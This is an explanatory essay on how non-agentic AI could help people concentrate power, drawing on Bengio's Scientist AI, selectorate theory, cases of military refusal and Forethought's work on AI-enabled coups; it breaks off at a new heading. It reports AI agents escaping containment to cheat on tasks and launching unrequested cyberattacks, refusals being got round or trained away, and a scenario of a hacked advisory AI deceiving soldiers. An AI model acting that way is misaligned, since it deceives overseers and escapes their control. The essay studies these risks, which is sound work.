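# How people could use non-agentic AI to concentrate power, and how they might be stopped

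## What are non-agentic AI and concentration of power?

Non-agentic AI, also called tool AI, answers questions, makes predictions or analyses data on request and pursues no goals of its own. Concentration of power is a shift that lets a few people get their way even when most others resist. Non-agentic AI could contribute to such a shift because the people who control it can use it for their own ends.

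An official in an interior ministry could ask a non-agentic AI system to rank every adult in the country by how likely they are to join a protest next month. The system would combine phone records, purchases and past arrests and return a list. It has no goals or plans and can't arrest anyone, but the official can. If the predictions are good, a police force too small to watch everyone could use the list to watch the few thousand people most likely to protest, which would give the official, rather than the system, more power.

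The official is the system's principal, the person or organisation whose purposes it serves. If the official harms citizens using a system that works as the official intended, that is misuse. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Most of the literature on non-agentic AI grew out of worry about misalignment, so its safety claims should be read with that in mind.

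### What makes a system an agent

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a leading advocate of non-agentic AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its intelligence, its affordances (the ways it can act on the world) and its goal-directedness. Each comes in degrees, so a system can be more or less of an agent.

Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions open to a system. In the paper's example, a person with locked-in syndrome may think well but has no affordances. An AI system on a sealed computer has a few, because it can influence the people who read its answers. An internet connection adds many more.

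Goal-directedness is harder to pin down. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) has no such preference if its training rewards it only for giving high probability to what happened, but it does have one if the developers count one category double. Similarly, the ministry's ranking model has no goal if it is trained neutrally on past protests. If the ministry trains it to treat missing a protester as twice as bad as flagging someone who stays at home, the model acquires the ministry's preference. That is no reason to fear that the model will rebel, but it shows how small a change can move a system along the scale.

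Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fall at several points on that scale. A model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed. Developers usually train it further on human ratings of its answers, which gives it goals. Even without that training, an outside program can turn it into an agent by giving it a goal and carrying out the actions it outputs.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one of them would prevent most such accidents. That is plausible for loss of control. But removing the AI's goals or affordances would do little to stop the official, who already has goals and a police force to carry them out, and needs the AI only for its intelligence.

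Non-agentic AI is AI that has no goals, such as a weather model. People often confuse having no goals with obeying instructions or having no means to act, but these properties don't always occur together. An AI agent that books a trip for its user is obedient, yet it pursues the user's goal through a series of steps. Whether its obedience is reassuring depends on who gives the orders. A superintelligent system locked in a box might have goals of its own but no way to act on them except by talking.

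### From tool AI to Scientist AI

The idea of tool AI took shape in an argument about a charity. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a later essay, traces the idea of tool AI to Karnofsky's 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, an early funder of AI safety work.

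Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. On his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, along with the alternatives and the likely consequences, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can choose which kind to build wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows it, and Karnofsky thought they could do so with nearly all existing software.

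Philosophers already had a similar notion, the oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) describes an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions, and concludes that even this would be hard to control. Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different. In the terms used above, the oracle in these discussions was typically an agent that lacked affordances but still had goals its keepers had to contain, whereas a tool had no goals.

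Power came up in 2012, but only in a limited way. Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun their rivals. Karnofsky replied that the right response was security measures to stop such developers from launching unsafe agents. That discussion was about programmers who release agents, which is a different problem from an official who uses AI only as a tool and reads its output carefully.

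In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Agents would be one class of product among many, and progress would not depend on them. Drexler granted that services can be put to good or bad uses and could empower bad actors, though they could also help others detect and defend against those actors. He also saw "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and warned that a set of linked services might begin to behave like an agent without anyone planning it.

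Scientist AI is the most developed design in this line. It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available observations and gives each theory a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by weighing what the theories imply. If D is the data, T a theory, X a question with its context and Y a possible answer, the ideal calculation is the standard one in Bayesian statistics:

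P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T.

Suppose that, given the data, there is a 70% probability that food prices drive protests and a 30% probability that people go because their friends go. For one resident, the price theory implies a 20% chance of attending and the friendship theory implies 60%. The machine should answer 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 32%. Real questions involve far too many theories to add up, so a neural network approximates the sum. Each question still has one correct answer given the data. Bengio and colleagues think this makes the machine safe, because if its answers are close to the correct ones, they can't also be selected for their effect on the world.

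*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the design in more detail. The training data is first relabelled so that claims are not treated as facts. For example, an informer's report that a neighbour is organising a strike is recorded as something the informer said, and a Predictor learns to estimate whether it is true. An Explainer helps by proposing intermediate statements, like the written steps of an argument. Ordinary program code around the Predictor withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated probability of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with staying silent. This check is a guardrail, a technical measure that blocks or flags forbidden uses.

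The word "disinterested" in the title refers to the training, which never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people act on its predictions. The Predictor can therefore learn to forecast what a schemer will do without being rewarded for scheming. The paper's main theorem caps the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor at the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of training error, which the paper argues is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. The second is the factor by which training might accidentally raise that share. The argument depends on both staying small, which the paper defends as plausible, but there is no built system in which to measure them.

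Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover people who deploy an honest Predictor in harmful ways, and does not stop anyone from making the Predictor a component of an agent. The 2025 paper gives the example of a user who models voters and the media to find the best way of suppressing opposition. It proposes a guardrail plus laws, regulation and treaties, since technical measures alone would not be enough. In a talk the same year, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) said that very intelligent machines could still be "instruments of power" in the wrong hands, even if humans never lost control of them. Honesty doesn't help here and may make things worse, because a ministry would get more use from a machine that gives little weight to rumours than from one that repeats them.

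### What exists in 2026

The leading commercial AI products of 2026 are agents. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* attributes the rapid growth of their abilities partly to scientific advances and partly to the money to be made from automating human work. By September 2026, agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had coordinated cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in a series of incidents that Bengio tries to explain in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*

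Scientist AI, by contrast, is still a proposal. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build it, plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and to use them first as guardrails on other companies' systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts the project's funding from the governments of Canada and Germany at 300 million Canadian dollars.

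Non-agentic AI in the everyday sense is already common, though. Programs that score, match, translate and forecast have been in use for years, and a ministry can rank its citizens without LawZero's technology. Many products can also be used either way, as when the same language model runs as an agent for one task and summarises a file for an analyst in another. Any evidence about how non-agentic AI affects power has to come from these ordinary uses. They are a fair guide to what officials and managers do with predictions, but a much weaker guide to what they would do with a machine as capable as the one Bengio describes.

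### What counts as power, and as too much of it

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their will even against resistance. In their 2026 framework, *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition to say that an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours, even if other people object.

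Power can grow before anyone uses it, since the official's chance of breaking up a protest rises as soon as the list exists. Power is also relative, so the official's advantage would shrink if the organisers had an equally good forecast of where the police would be. It might not vanish, because the official would still have the police.

Stead and Hobbs reserve the word "extreme" for concentrations of power worse than familiar ones such as monopolies and authoritarian governments. Under their definition, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A government that uses rankings to win one more election has concentrated power but falls far short of this definition.

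Acquisition can happen because a few actors have better AI models than everyone else, whether they pulled ahead gradually, made a sudden leap or seized control of someone else's systems. It can also happen because they control the chips and data centres that AI runs on. The official's case fits another category, which Stead and Hobbs call asymmetric advantage, where an actor combines AI with something it already has. The official already has a security service, and the list would be much less useful to someone without one.

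The majority can lose power politically, as when a government represses its opponents or escapes the control of its courts and parliament. It can also lose power economically, if wages disappear or everyone depends on one supplier. Stead and Hobbs add military coercion and control over what people know and believe. They do not separate the harms that require AI agents from those that don't, but the distinction matters. Surveillance and selective censorship need little more than prediction and ranking. Replacing most workers would usually take systems that act, or tools good enough to let a few people do the work of many.

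The ranking list contributes least to entrenchment. Rulers have historically needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and ordinary people to work, fight and enforce the law. Stead and Hobbs expect power to become entrenched if AI takes over those roles, if one country or company gains a self-reinforcing lead, if society comes to depend on particular systems, or if values built into those systems outlast the people who chose them. A list does none of this on its own. The official can use it to decide whom to arrest, but police officers still have to make the arrests, and they can refuse.

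## Does an AI without goals make its owner less dangerous?

An AI without goals leaves its owner somewhat less dangerous, because the owner still depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. An owner with obedient AI agents might not need those people. But this protection is limited, because anyone who runs a good question-answering system can turn it into an agent with a short program, and some tools of repression don't need an agent.

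### The case for yes

A system without goals has no reason to plot. Karnofsky argued that because a tool isn't instructed to maximise anything, there is no reason to expect it to trick its users when it displays its results. A system without goals also won't start a surveillance programme on its own initiative, or keep one going after its owner loses interest.

An AI's answers can still change the world by accident. If it forecasts a landslide election win, for example, some voters may stay at home. Bengio and colleagues suggest that Scientist AI could predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it can't favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

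The political argument matters more here. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocracies can be only so repressive today because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits on how inhumane they will be. Suppose the official at the interior ministry wants to detain 3,000 people in one night. With only a ranked list, the official needs drivers, guards and clerks, any of whom might stall, warn a relative or leak the list. If the official had AI agents that could fly drones, lock doors and freeze bank accounts, a dozen technicians might be enough to carry out the detentions.

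Removing agency probably also limits the damage that people can do with today's systems. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?* that when a system is less capable than humans, agency makes its misuse more severe, because an agent can pursue a dangerous objective by itself once someone gives it one. Attackers also have more ways to attack an agent than a plain language model.

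This assumes that the people in between actually exercise judgement. A clerk who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably check less carefully as they come to trust the system. Refusing also requires knowing what the order is for. A police officer who receives an address may not know that a model chose it, or why.

### Turning answers into actions

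Bengio and colleagues say themselves that Scientist AI needs further measures against misuse. One of their worries is that someone will turn it into an agent, perhaps for military or economic purposes, which takes four steps:

1. Choose a goal and ask the system what to do next to reach it.
2. Carry out the answer.
3. Add what happened to the information that the system receives.
4. Ask again.

Say the official wants fewer than 500 people at next month's protest. Call that goal G, and call the record of everything that has happened so far h. For each possible action a, a short program asks the system for

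P(G | h, a),

which is the probability of reaching the goal given the record and the action. It might get 35% for banning the march, 45% for arresting the organisers and 50% for closing the nearest stations. The program picks the highest number and closes the stations. When the organisers respond by moving the march, the program adds that fact to h and asks again, and the numbers change.

Every answer in this loop can be honest, and the only preference among outcomes is in the program, which contains the goal and the rule "pick the highest number". Scientist AI is designed without the lasting memory that an agent needs to pursue a goal, but the growing record supplies it. A user could build such a loop without thinking of it as an agent.

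At the second step, a manager can still refuse to close the stations if the program emails the railway, but nobody has to agree if the program is connected to the station gates. The ministry decides what the program is connected to, and a non-agentic AI has no influence over that decision.

Bengio and colleagues propose using another copy of Scientist AI as the guardrail, which must be at least as capable as the system it guards. This could work well against an outsider who rents access. It is much weaker against the owner, since a ministry that owns the system can raise the permitted risk from 5% to 100%. Each step of a harmful plan can also look harmless on its own, such as closing a station for repairs, so the guardrail would need to see the whole record.

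### Why owners would close the loop

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to close the loop, letting software carry out the AI's answers without waiting for a person's approval.

The first is speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a human supervisor takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. As the AI gets faster, the human causes a larger share of the remaining delay, and replacing the human becomes more tempting.

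Eventually the human may stop adding anything. Branwen's example is advanced chess, in which people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to the program but still helped win games by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

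Branwen's second reason is that agents should be better at finding answers. An agent can choose which data to collect, how long to think and which experiment to run next. It can also do whatever a tool does, by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn which situations acting doesn't help in, and it doesn't establish how big the advantage is. Language models have learned a great deal from predicting text without acting, so the argument from speed seems stronger.

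The market has gone the way Branwen expected, but a ministry, unlike a trading firm, has no competitor to undercut it if it takes an hour to approve an arrest. It may even want a person in the loop to take the blame. Its main reason to remove that person is that they might refuse, so the rulers with the most to fear from refusal have the strongest motive to automate. Armies do face rivals, and they also run short of people. Branwen says the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and he saw signs that operational pressure was turning human control into a formality.

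Promoting tools while restricting agents could also create danger later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* argues that tools that are good at planning would make agents suddenly more capable once someone built them. The essay considers speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools, so that powerful agents arrive before too much planning ability has accumulated. That remedy is a poor fit if the worry is about owners, since it would give them agents sooner. But the overhang is a concern with owners too, because a government with an excellent non-agentic planner would need only a short program to turn it into an excellent agent.

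### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung ask whether making advanced AI obey its operators simply replaces one danger with another. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that outperforms humans at virtually every intellectual task and pursues goals. It has four premises:

1. Such a system would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
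2. If it were misaligned, it would probably try to, because power is useful for almost any goal.
3. If it were aligned, it would do what its operators wanted, so they could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Operators can't carry out long plans with a system they don't control, so large-scale misuse depends on alignment.

If all four hold, better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely and a takeover by its operators more likely.

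Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume the first premise and defend the second against two objections. One objection is that extreme power may not serve most goals much better than moderate power, especially once the system considers what it would lose in a fight. They reply that a sufficiently superior system would lose little. The other objection is that AI may act on a collection of habits instead of pursuing a single goal. They reply that habits can include grabbing power, as they do in many people. Neither reply is conclusive, and they claim only that the second premise is credible.

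They don't think the third premise is true by definition. A system aligned with everyone's interests would leave its operators nobody to dominate. A system that only shares its operators' current goals would also be less useful for a long conspiracy than one that adopts their new goals whenever they change their minds.

In practice, however, whoever controls the training can use the same methods to instil different goals. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI, which trains a model on another model's feedback, acknowledged that it also makes harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the trade-off as an empirical question whose answer could differ between methods, and they call their own conclusion speculative.

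They point out an exception to their own fourth premise. A very powerful system that is only partly under control might still do catastrophic damage in a single act of misuse, without a long plan.

The argument as stated assumes a system with goals, so it doesn't cover non-agentic AI. The second premise no longer applies, since power is of no use to a system without goals. The third still holds in a different form, because a predictor doesn't try to do what its operators want but does answer their questions accurately, which may be nearly as useful to someone planning a purge. The fourth premise is then no reassurance, because an honest predictor is a reliable tool, unlike a misaligned agent, which may wreck its owner's plans.

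Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly conclude in a footnote that less agency means less risk from misalignment but more from misuse. They reason that a superhuman agent whose goals included resisting misuse would probably succeed, while a system without agency couldn't try.

Suppose the official could choose among three equally clever systems. An obedient agent would plan the crackdown and carry it out. A non-agentic system would plan it but leave the official to find people willing to carry it out. An agent that reliably refused would neither plan it nor carry it out. The footnote is right that the non-agentic system is more dangerous than the agent that refuses, and the case for yes is right that it is less dangerous than the obedient agent. But the official would never choose the agent that refuses, so such agents will protect people only if someone else builds them and the official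 can't get a system that would help.

### Should an AI be able to refuse?

An official might ask an AI to rank judges by how easily someone could blackmail them. A human analyst given the same request might resign or call a newspaper. A system without values has no basis for objecting, so it will estimate these probabilities just as it would estimate the chance of rain. A guardrail might block the request, but it is a separate part that the owner can remove.

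An agent that could refuse orders would restore some of the resistance that is lost when machines replace people. It could also refuse more reliably than a human, since every copy would refuse the same order and it would have no family to threaten.

But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that users keep finding prompts that get round the refusals present methods produce, and that a tiny amount of further training can overwrite them. A government that holds the trained model could therefore remove the refusals much as it would remove a guardrail.

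Making the refusals permanent conflicts with what many safety researchers want, which is for AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct its goals after building it. Corrigibility also lets a new owner repurpose the system. A system that resisted every attempt to change its values would be harder to misuse, but its developers couldn't fix those values if they had got them slightly wrong. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether a tendency to keep stable goals could reduce misuse without making a takeover much more likely, but nobody has shown that it can.

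An AI system can refuse an order without resisting human control. For example, it could refuse a ministry's order to rank judges and still let people switch it off. That seems much safer than secretly sabotaging the ministry, because the system's developers can still find and correct its mistakes. The refusal would protect the judges from an ordinary user, but not from whoever controls the training, who could retrain the system to comply. A corrigible model, meaning one that lets people correct it, cannot prevent this, so people would have to limit who may retrain it.

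Refusal also gives power to whoever decides what the models refuse. If one company's models run a country's tax offices and courts, that company's list of forbidden tasks begins to work like a law that no parliament passed. People would readily accept a rule against blackmailing judges, but they would have reason to object if the models refused to help an elected government regulate the company.

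### Whose control does Microsoft's code protect?

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which sets behavioural boundaries for its own models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The 37-page draft aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, told Reuters in an interview that the code was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

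THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements come close to describing a model that can decline a request but doesn't resist human control.

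Putting human control first settles disputes between a person and a machine, but not between two people. The official who orders the ranking is human, and so are the residents on the list. If "human control" means control by whoever is authorised to use the system, a perfectly compliant model could help the official act against all the residents.

Microsoft AI stated a broader aim in an earlier description of "humanist superintelligence", promising AI that works in the service of "people and humanity more generally", without high degrees of autonomy. In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's terms, that would make everyone the target of alignment, which is the version that could avoid their trade-off. But somebody has to give the instructions and control the off switch on humanity's behalf, and the code will protect the public only to the extent that it specifies who may do so and what they may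 not order.

Microsoft is seeking outside feedback on the principles in its AI code of conduct, which include bans on certain actions, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). Consultation can improve the rules, but the company still decides which comments to accept. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code applies to the models Microsoft makes but not to those it hosts for other developers. A ministry that disliked the rules could rent another company's model from the same data centre.

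### Which tools of repression need an agent?

Amodei lists four ways powerful AI could help a government seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He has a stake in the matter, since his company, Anthropic, supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, although he also names AI companies among the possible culprits. Most of the list concerns systems far more capable than today's. It doesn't separate agents from tools, but the four uses differ a great deal in how much they depend on agents.

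Fully autonomous weapons need agents. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, steered locally by AI and coordinated by a more powerful AI, which could defeat any army or follow every citizen around. A non-agentic system could help to design the drones and recognise targets. But once its predictions steer a weapon that fires without a person's approval, the conversion loop is complete and the whole system is an agent. Amodei's main fear about these weapons is that too few people will have their "fingers on the button". Keeping humans in charge would limit the size of such a force. Even if one operator could handle 100 drones, a million drones would take 10,000 operators per shift, and some of them might refuse to fire on a crowd.

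Surveillance mostly doesn't need agents. Amodei describes a government that uses AI to read everyone's communications and list all the people who disagree with it, including those who have never said so openly. Transcribing, summarising and ranking are ordinary work for a non-agentic system. Breaking into computers around the world to collect the data would probably take agents, but a government can often just order a phone company to hand over its records. Amodei also thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, though until recently nobody could have sorted through that many recordings.

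Propaganda is an intermediate case. A non-agentic system can write a different leaflet for every voter and predict which one will work, and ordinary software can send them out. Amodei is more worried about an AI companion that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all of their opinions. This requires a system that remembers the person, tries a message, observes the effect and adjusts, which is the conversion loop again with a citizen's beliefs as the goal. It is uncertain how well this would work. Amodei's evidence is that some people already form intense attachments to chatbots, which falls far short of showing that a government could brainwash most of a population.

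An AI doesn't need to be an agent to give strategic advice. Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" would advise a leader on diplomacy, military strategy and the best use of the other three tools, which a question-answering system could do. An honest system might serve a dictator better than human advisers, who may resort to flattery to protect their careers. The dictator would still need people to carry out the plan, but a good enough system could also predict who would refuse and suggest replacements.

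Amodei would ban two of the four outright within democracies: domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He considers autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder cases, because democracies also need them for defence. A ban on AI agents would miss much of what he most wants to forbid, because a government could do nearly all of the surveillance and much of the propaganda without them. He also says that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when people would realise what was happening and resist.

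## Whose cooperation do the powerful need, and can AI replace it?

A ruler needs people to fight, make arrests and run the state. The ruler also needs the support of a smaller group who are powerful enough to put someone else in charge. Non-agentic AI can take over much of the desk work, so a ruler could repress opponents with fewer officials. Replacing the people who make arrests or fire on crowds would take robots and AI agents.

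In an interview with Harvard's Belfer Center, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth described how rulers rely on the obedience and help of people in several "pillars of support", including civil servants, judges and the security forces. Chenoweth traced the idea to Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action.

The people a ruler depends on matter in different ways. A general with tanks in the capital might be able to remove the ruler. A single clerk couldn't, but if every clerk stopped work, nobody would pay the general's troops.

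### Why smaller coalitions bring private rewards

Selectorate theory explains how a ruler's need for supporters shapes policy. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone who could become one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in power. If coalition members defect and the ruler can't quickly replace them, the ruler loses power.

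The coalition a leader needs can be smaller than the electorate. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal adult suffrage, but Saddam depended only on the Republican Guard and his own clan. India had free elections, but in many districts a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so its leaders needed the support of fewer people than the size of the electorate suggested.

Rulers can reward their supporters with private goods, which only those supporters receive, such as contracts, cash and protection from the law. They can also provide public goods, which benefit everyone, such as public health and the rule of law.

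Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend and needs 1,000 supporters, most of whom own businesses. Dividing the money among them gives each one $100,000. Spending it on honest courts and a reliable power supply would be worth $150,000 a year to each supporter, so the ruler does better by funding those, and the rest of the country benefits too.

Now suppose the ruler needs only 100 supporters. Each could get $1 million in cash, while the public goods are still worth only $150,000 to each. A rival who offered cash would win them over, so the ruler pays them and lets the courts and power stations decay. Cash becomes the better offer below about 667 supporters, where an equal share of the budget exceeds $150,000. Real rulers spend on both, but they shift toward cash as they need fewer supporters.

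A smaller coalition can also be more loyal. A rival can't credibly promise a permanent place to everyone who helps with a takeover. The lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* treat a defector's chance of a place in a future coalition as the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the selectorate is 2,000 party members, that chance falls from 50% to 5% when the coalition shrinks from 1,000 to 100. Each supporter then has ten times as much money to lose and a much smaller chance of getting it back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders who care only about staying in office would choose a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in a country with universal suffrage and rigged elections.

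Two of the theory's originators have helped test it. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023), in *Political Life Cycles*, found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, but that coalition size matters more. Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, found that districts with smaller coalitions got more private goods, such as maize vouchers. They also counted road construction as a private good, so the line between public and private goods isn't always obvious.

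AI could shrink the coalition by making a powerful supporter unnecessary. A ruler may have to keep an intelligence chief happy because only the chief's analysts can find dissidents. If a model could find them, the ruler could dismiss the chief. AI could also make supporters easier to replace without abolishing their jobs, because a newcomer could use it to do an experienced official's work. This would give a ruler an advantage similar to that of Soviet leaders, who could replace a disloyal member of the coalition with almost any citizen. But dismissing thousands of clerks might not change the coalition if the clerks could never have brought the ruler down.

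### When repression costs less than concession

People outside the coalition can still revolt. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this threat can lead an elite to give outsiders power. When citizens threaten a revolution, the elite can promise them a share of its income, repress them or create a democracy. The promise is weak because the elite can break it once the unrest is over. Democracy is more credible because it lets citizens set taxes themselves.

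Suppose repression would destroy a fraction κ (kappa) of the elite's income y, and a concession large enough to prevent a revolution would cost the elite a fraction c of it. Repression leaves the elite with (1 − κ)y, and concession leaves it with (1 − c)y. The elite therefore concedes if κ is greater than c and represses if κ is smaller.

Suppose democracy would cost the elite 20% of its income in taxes. A promise to pay the same taxes would cost only 10% on average if the elite has an even chance of breaking it. If repression costs 25%, the elite will make the promise, or create a democracy if the citizens won't settle for a promise. If repression costs 15%, the elite will still make the promise, but it will repress the citizens rather than accept democracy. If repression costs 5%, the elite will repress the citizens even if they would settle for a promise. So as repression gets cheaper,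 the elite stops accepting democracy before it stops making promises that it may later break.

In a related paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that citizens may take a small concession as a sign of weakness and demand more. The elite may then have to choose between repression and full democracy, so cheaper repression could deprive citizens of democracy rather than just a modest reform.

AI could make repression cheaper for the elite. If it helped the police arrest 200 organisers instead of fighting 50,000 people in the streets, the elite's shops and factories would suffer less damage. It would do less to reduce losses from foreign sanctions, which Acemoglu and Robinson also count as a cost of repression. AI could also make a revolution easier by helping citizens organise.

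In the basic version of the model, repression always succeeds once the elite chooses it. In practice, the elite has to rely on an army or a police force, which may not obey.

### What happened when soldiers and officials refused

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied 40 cases between 1946 and 2014 in which a dictator faced mostly peaceful mass protests that the police couldn't contain, and turned to the army. In 19 cases the army attacked the protesters. In 15 it declined to use large-scale force or openly sided with the opposition, which they call a loyalty shift. In the other six it staged a coup. Sorting their cases by outcome gives these totals:

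| What the army did | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 1 (one outcome unknown) |

Democracy followed far more often when the army refused to carry out repression than when it complied. That doesn't prove the refusal caused it, because an army is more likely to abandon a ruler who already looks beaten.

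In the Philippines in 1986, some troops defected from President Ferdinand Marcos, and civilians surrounded them to protect them. *Military-protester relations* recounts that soldiers and pilots still loyal to Marcos refused to attack the civilians. More soldiers then defected, Marcos fled and the opposition leader, Corazon Aquino, became president. The East German and Czechoslovak armies stayed in their barracks in 1989, and both countries became democracies. In Tunisia in 2011, according to Dawson College's *Changing sides doesn't always make for transformation* (2017), senior commanders allegedly refused President Ben Ali's orders to attack unarmed protesters. Ben Ali went into exile.

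Refusal didn't always turn out so well. The South Korean army stayed in its barracks during the protests of 1960 and the president fell, but a general soon seized power in a coup. In Beijing in 1989, a few soldiers reportedly fraternised with the demonstrators, but no whole unit joined them and the army killed hundreds of people.

Protesters' behaviour seems to affect whether soldiers obey. Stephan and Chenoweth found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. They argue that soldiers and civil servants are more willing to change sides when the opposition doesn't threaten their lives.

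Civilian officials have refused orders too. In October 1973, the US attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and the deputy attorney general, William Ruckelshaus, refused President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Their refusals didn't stop the order, because Nixon could turn to the next official in line, Robert Bork, who carried it out. But they helped turn the public against Nixon, who resigned the following August.

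People can also resist by doing their jobs badly. Dawson College quotes the Serbian organiser Ivan Marovic: "Insubordination is easy to punish, but incompetence is not." *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård, 2016) counts such shirking by the security forces as a form of defection, and finds that defection substantially improves a nonviolent campaign's chances of success.

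### The argument that loyal AI could replace them

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the check that comes from needing other people's cooperation. Today, anyone planning a military coup has to persuade soldiers to take part. In established democracies soldiers rarely do, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, and obeyed one person, that person wouldn't have to persuade anybody. AI workers could also keep the economy going through a strike. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped, so the winning coalition could shrink to almost nobody.

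Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect AI to be so obedient by default, since many people will press for systems that follow the law. But a head of state often formally commands the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience from military AI. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. In a war, a government may deploy the system before anyone has settled the question. A coup also wouldn't require automating the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep the other forces from intervening.

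The argument depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber attack, and on robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledged that this was far beyond the AI of April 2025. Replacing soldiers would require agentic AI, so most of the military argument doesn't apply to non-agentic AI.

Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let them use those powers against their opponents. AI could also weaken soldiers' resistance without replacing the soldiers. Coups often succeed by creating the impression that they can't fail. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for advice, and a group of officers hacks it to tell everyone that their coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The other soldiers don't resist, even though the system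 has only given advice.

### Six jobs, from analyst to soldier

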